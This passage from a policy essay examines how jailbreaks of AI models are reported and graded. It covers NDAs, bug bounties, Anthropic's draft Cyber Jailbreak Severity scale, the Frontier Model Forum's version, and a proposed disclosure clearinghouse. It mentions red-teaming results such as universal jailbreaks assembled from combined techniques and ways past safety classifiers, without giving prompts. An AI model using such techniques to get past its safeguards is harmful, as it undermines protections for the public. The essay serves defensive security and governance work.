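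Developers can warn each other. According to the *Progress Update* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, its member companies have shared vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks among themselves, so a finding may reach OpenAI through Anthropic even if the finder can't send it to OpenAI. But the finder has no way to check whether it did, and this sharing doesn't help developers outside the Forum.

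Barton-Cooper and Gleave think NDAs also drive researchers away. They cite users of Hacker News, a discussion site, who complained that OpenAI's bounty for GPT-5.5 would silence them and leave them no recourse if the company rejected their report. One wrote that the work was in his field but that an NDA was "a lot to ask". But complaining on a forum is easy, and the comments don't show how many capable people stayed away. Anthropic has written that without legitimate and well-paid channels, somebody might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

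They also suspect that fear of lawsuits makes companies ignore reports. Legal scholars have warned that a developer who writes down a risk may help a future plaintiff prove negligence. This could explain some of the silence, but companies may also lack the time to read every report. Ignoring a report also offers little legal protection, because the sender still has a copy.

### What researchers do by themselves

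Researchers who haven't signed an agreement decide for themselves what to publish. Zou and colleagues published their attack code, while AISI withheld its code. FAR.AI's security leaderboard team published mostly totals and prices.

All three notified the developers first. Notification can be useful even when a researcher tests only published techniques, which developers can read about too. A developer may know every technique and still not know that a particular combination works on its own model. FAR.AI worked mostly with public techniques, and most of its expert's combinations still worked on Grok 4.5. An email takes the researcher little effort, and it could tell the developer which combination works and on which requests.

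The better excuse for not notifying anyone is that reports may go unanswered. Piao and colleagues recount that Boucher and colleagues told several companies that a single invisible change to a text's encoding could mislead their language systems. Boucher's team got little response, and most of the companies didn't fix the problem at the time.

Researchers also take a legal risk by testing, because asking a model for harmful answers usually breaks the developer's terms of use. Many bug bounties include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mention AI, compared with 18% of the others. If a policy excludes jailbreaks, however, its safe harbour may not cover people who look for them.

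### Rating a jailbreak

A developer that listens to a finder may still disagree about how severe the jailbreak is. Gleave's team has had this disagreement with companies it knows well. Severity was also the main point of dispute between Anthropic and the US government over Fable 5. When the model returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

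A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain is how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, and to get the top score it must produce expert-level output or save experts a lot of time. Breadth is the number of different attack tasks it works on. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

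The reviewer adds the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. If the capability gain is zero, the reviewer stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use.

Reviewers can raise the level afterwards but can't lower it. They might raise it because the jailbreak produced one very dangerous result, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, because it is worse when combined with other open findings, or because no fix is likely soon. The last reason makes more sense if it covers only techniques that developers can't block even with a classifier trained on them. Nobody can remove the weakness that makes jailbreaks possible, so a broader reading would raise every score.

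Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, the flaw in the Log4j software that came to light in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would rate as severe because the attacker would have gained a great deal. The same finding today would rate CJS-0, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell and attackers no longer need the model to find it.

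Capability gain applies the idea of substitution to tools instead of jailbreaks. It counts only what a single jailbreak lets attackers do that they couldn't have done by other means, just as *Q* and *P* counted only such damage in the earlier calculation. This is sensible because it keeps developers from spending weeks on a technique that gets attackers nothing new.

The axis also happens to suit Anthropic, which had defended itself over Fable 5 by showing that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report. On this scale, that argument would bring a jailbreak's score to zero or close to it. That doesn't make the axis wrong, but somebody other than the developer should choose which tools to compare the model with.

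The capability gain that a reviewer assigns to a jailbreak can depend heavily on which existing tools the reviewer uses for comparison. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models, and the same jailbreak works on both. If each company's reviewer counts the other company's jailbroken model as an existing tool, both can score the capability gain as zero, and neither company has to do anything. More generally, every model would be judged against the worst-defended model on the market. Reviewers could avoid this by comparing the jailbroken model with what attackers can get without using that jailbreak on any model.

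### When secrecy lowers the score

Under Anthropic's draft, a technique that is already public gets the full discoverability score. A technique gets zero if it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

The axis is reasonable for deciding what to fix tonight, since the developer should hurry if thousands of people have the prompt. But it combines how many people have the technique now with how long someone else would take to find it. A finder who stays silent affects only the number of people who have it now, as the two separate discoveries of Heartbleed showed.

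Suppose that a researcher finds a universal jailbreak within an hour and reports it under an NDA. It would score zero for discoverability, the same as an attack that took AISI months to develop, even though anyone else could find it just as quickly. Its chance of being rediscovered, Rescorla's *r*, is high, which makes it one of the most valuable jailbreaks to fix. A jailbreak of Fable 5 may have been such a case. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, mentions reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model within days of its release. If they used the same technique, Amazon's discretion did little to keep it from anyone who was looking.

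The rule also gives the developer some influence over its own score, since the developer decides how strict the NDA is. If a finder insists on the right to publish, an otherwise identical jailbreak may be rated more severe. If prizes depended on severity, a finder who agreed to keep quiet would earn less.

Giving each question its own score would solve most of this. It would also help test whether fixes deplete the supply of jailbreaks, a use that the draft doesn't mention. If they do, jailbreaks reported against each new version of a safeguard should take longer and longer to find, so developers could provide evidence on depletion by publishing the hours spent finding each one. If the score also reflected secrecy, a fall might only mean that more finders had signed NDAs.

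### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has since published its own scale. Kumari reported in *Explained* on November 9, 2026 that the Forum had released Version 1.0 and would take comments until December 21. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the Forum advises against relying on the scale until then.

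The scale closely resembles Anthropic's draft, though Tom's Hardware couldn't confirm that Anthropic had helped to write it. It also covers cyberattacks and has the same four components under slightly different names. Reviewers now grade each component from zero to three, group them under severity and likelihood, and then combine them.

| | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum's Version 1.0 |
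|---|---|---|
| Highest capability gain | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts | About what the model could do with no safeguards |
| Narrowest scope | Works on a single vulnerability | Works for one action or target |
| Hardest to discover | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Takes heavy spending, privileged access or specialised infrastructure |
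| Easiest to discover | Already public, or nearly as easy to get | Anyone can look it up |
| Effect of capability gain on the total | A zero ends the scoring | Sets a floor and a ceiling for the rest |

The most interesting difference is in how the two scales grade discovery. Tom's Hardware describes the Forum's lowest grade in terms of money, access and equipment, and doesn't mention confidentiality. If the Forum no longer lowers a jailbreak's score for being kept secret, it has fixed the main fault in Anthropic's version, which can give a zero to a jailbreak that took little effort to find just because the finder told nobody else.

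The new top grade for capability gain is also useful. Cunningham and colleagues found that some ways of getting past Anthropic's classifiers made Claude much worse at science questions. A jailbreak like that should fall short of the top grade, because the model performs worse than it would without safeguards. A developer that can't stop all jailbreaks could still show that the remaining ones give attackers less capability.

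The Forum kept the moving baseline, so a jailbreak can still score lower because another model is poorly defended. In one example from Tom's Hardware, a jailbroken model helps an attacker flood a website with traffic. The attacker gains little, since criminals already sell that service and other models with fewer safeguards might help as well. The problem hardly matters for flooding websites, but a rival model's weak safeguards would be a poor excuse for leaving open a jailbreak that helps find unknown flaws in a power company's software. The Forum does say that developers shouldn't ignore a jailbreak that scores zero and should handle it under their usual policies.

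Neither scale covers biological or chemical weapons, where developers have put much of their effort. The basic idea would still apply, but the baseline would be harder to agree on. A reviewer can run a scanner on Log4j to see whether it finds the flaw, but nobody can safely run a similar test of whether an answer about a pathogen gives an attacker more than the textbooks do.

### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

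Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to take grading away from the developers. They propose an independent clearinghouse where anybody could report a jailbreak once, at any time of year. It would check who the sender was, grade the jailbreak on a standard scale with help from outside specialists, and tell every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time. The developers would have limited time to build a fix, and could share training data for their classifiers through the clearinghouse. Afterwards, the finder could publish with credit and collect a bounty funded jointly by the developers.

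They don't expect this soon, so they also ask each developer to make some changes now. An NDA should cover full prompts and harmful answers but let the finder describe the work in general terms once a fix is in place or an agreed period has passed. It should also let the finder tell governments and other affected developers. Developers should publish their grading rules and let an independent expert hear appeals. If a company's leaders overrule the expert, its published statistics should include that decision.

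Parts of this already exist. The cyber programme for Fable 5 takes reports from anyone without an NDA and allows those reports to be shared with other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also point to FLARE-AI, an open-source tool for sending reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. Academics at six American universities released it in July 2026. It does some of the same job without a new institution, but still relies on AI developers choosing to respond. Piao and colleagues cite earlier calls for standard report forms, legal protection for researchers, and a way to relay reports between companies. The relay matters because many AI products run on another company's model, and a customer who jailbreaks a shopping assistant may not know whose model it uses.

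CERT/CC's 45-day disclosure rule would need some changes for jailbreaks. Users can at least switch off a product with a software bug, but the public would have no similar way to protect itself if CERT/CC published a working jailbreak for biological weapons on day 45. CERT/CC could keep the deadline but publish only which models were affected, how broadly the jailbreak worked, and whether the developer had responded.

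A clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for every major model, which would make it an attractive target for spies and criminals. It may also go easy on developers if they pay for the bounties and help write the grading scale. Its designers aren't neutral, since Barton-Cooper finds jailbreaks himself and FAR.AI tests models for developers, including OpenAI. Still, finders know where the current system fails, and most of what they want is ordinary practice in software security.

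### Which reforms depend on depletion

The endless supply of jailbreaks causes the most trouble for bounties. If xAI had paid $25,000, the top prize in Anthropic's May 2025 bounty, for each of the 385 universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI's expert assembled for Grok 4.5, it would have spent $9.6 million on combinations of the same 67 techniques. A developer could avoid this by paying the full prize only for a new technique family, or for an attack that still works after the last fix. Prices may already reflect the problem. Of the 33 bounties that published rewards for AI flaws, four paid less for them than for ordinary flaws, and Piao and colleagues suggest this could be because AI flaws are easier to find. But nine paid more, so most companies don't seem to fear having to pay for an endless supply.

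An embargo is useful only if a fix, or at least a partial defence, will be ready by the time it ends. It will slow skilled attackers for long only if the next jailbreak is harder to find, but it can stop people who only copy published prompts even if the next one is just as easy to find.

Telling every affected developer at once makes each fix more useful. Suppose the same jailbreak works on four equally capable hosted models. If the finder tells only one developer, an attacker can switch to one of the other three and lose nothing. If the finder tells all four, and each has an independent 80% chance of blocking the jailbreak, the chance that it stops working on all four is 41%. The attacker can still look for a new jailbreak, so against skilled people the gain again depends on how hard that is. An equally capable open-weight model would eliminate the gain.

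The case for legal protection, published grading rules and the right to inform governments doesn't depend on whether the supply of jailbreaks can be depleted. If anything, governments need the information more if jailbreaks can't be fixed, because they then have to decide who should have access to a model and what other defences to build.

The clearinghouse's statistics don't depend on depletion either, and they could help measure it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want it to publish the frequency and severity of jailbreaks and the time each developer takes to fix them. A count of reports, though, goes up when more people are looking, a problem Rescorla and his critics also had with software bugs. Time to fix can favor a developer that blocks one string in an afternoon over a rival that spends three weeks on the whole family of techniques. The clearinghouse could address both problems by recording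 how many hours each jailbreak took to find and by trying fresh variants after the developer says it is fixed.

### If a jailbreak is only a demonstration

OpenAI's remark that jailbreaks aren't standalone flaws suggests a more radical view, that a successful jailbreak demonstrates something everybody already knew about the model. On this view, nobody should treat it as a bug that can be patched. Piao and colleagues conclude from such statements that AI companies are selling products they admit they can never fix, or at least not directly. In the companies' defence, they add that nobody expects a spell-checker to refuse to correct the spelling in an abusive letter, so perhaps people are asking AI companies for something they never asked of other software.

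If the companies are right, they should focus on safeguards outside the model. Kumari reports that Microsoft advises customers to assume that attackers can manipulate a model, to restrict the data it can reach, and to require a person's approval for sensitive actions. These measures don't depend on how many jailbreaks exist, since an assistant that can't open payroll files, for example, won't leak them.

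This is good advice for prompt injection and for AI agents that work inside a company's systems. It helps much less against someone who wants instructions for a weapon, because the text of the answer is all the attacker needs. In that case, the developer can only try to block the answer or control who can ask.

Anthropic seems to be moving towards the second of these for cybersecurity. It lists penetration testing and writing exploits among the tasks that professionals do every day and attackers also want done. It expects Fable 5 to block these tasks until the company has better ways to restrict access to users it knows are legitimate. Verifying users would let a developer allow honest ones to do more while keeping strict classifiers for everyone else. Attackers could still steal or borrow a trusted account, so a developer would also want reports of jailbreaks that work on those accounts.
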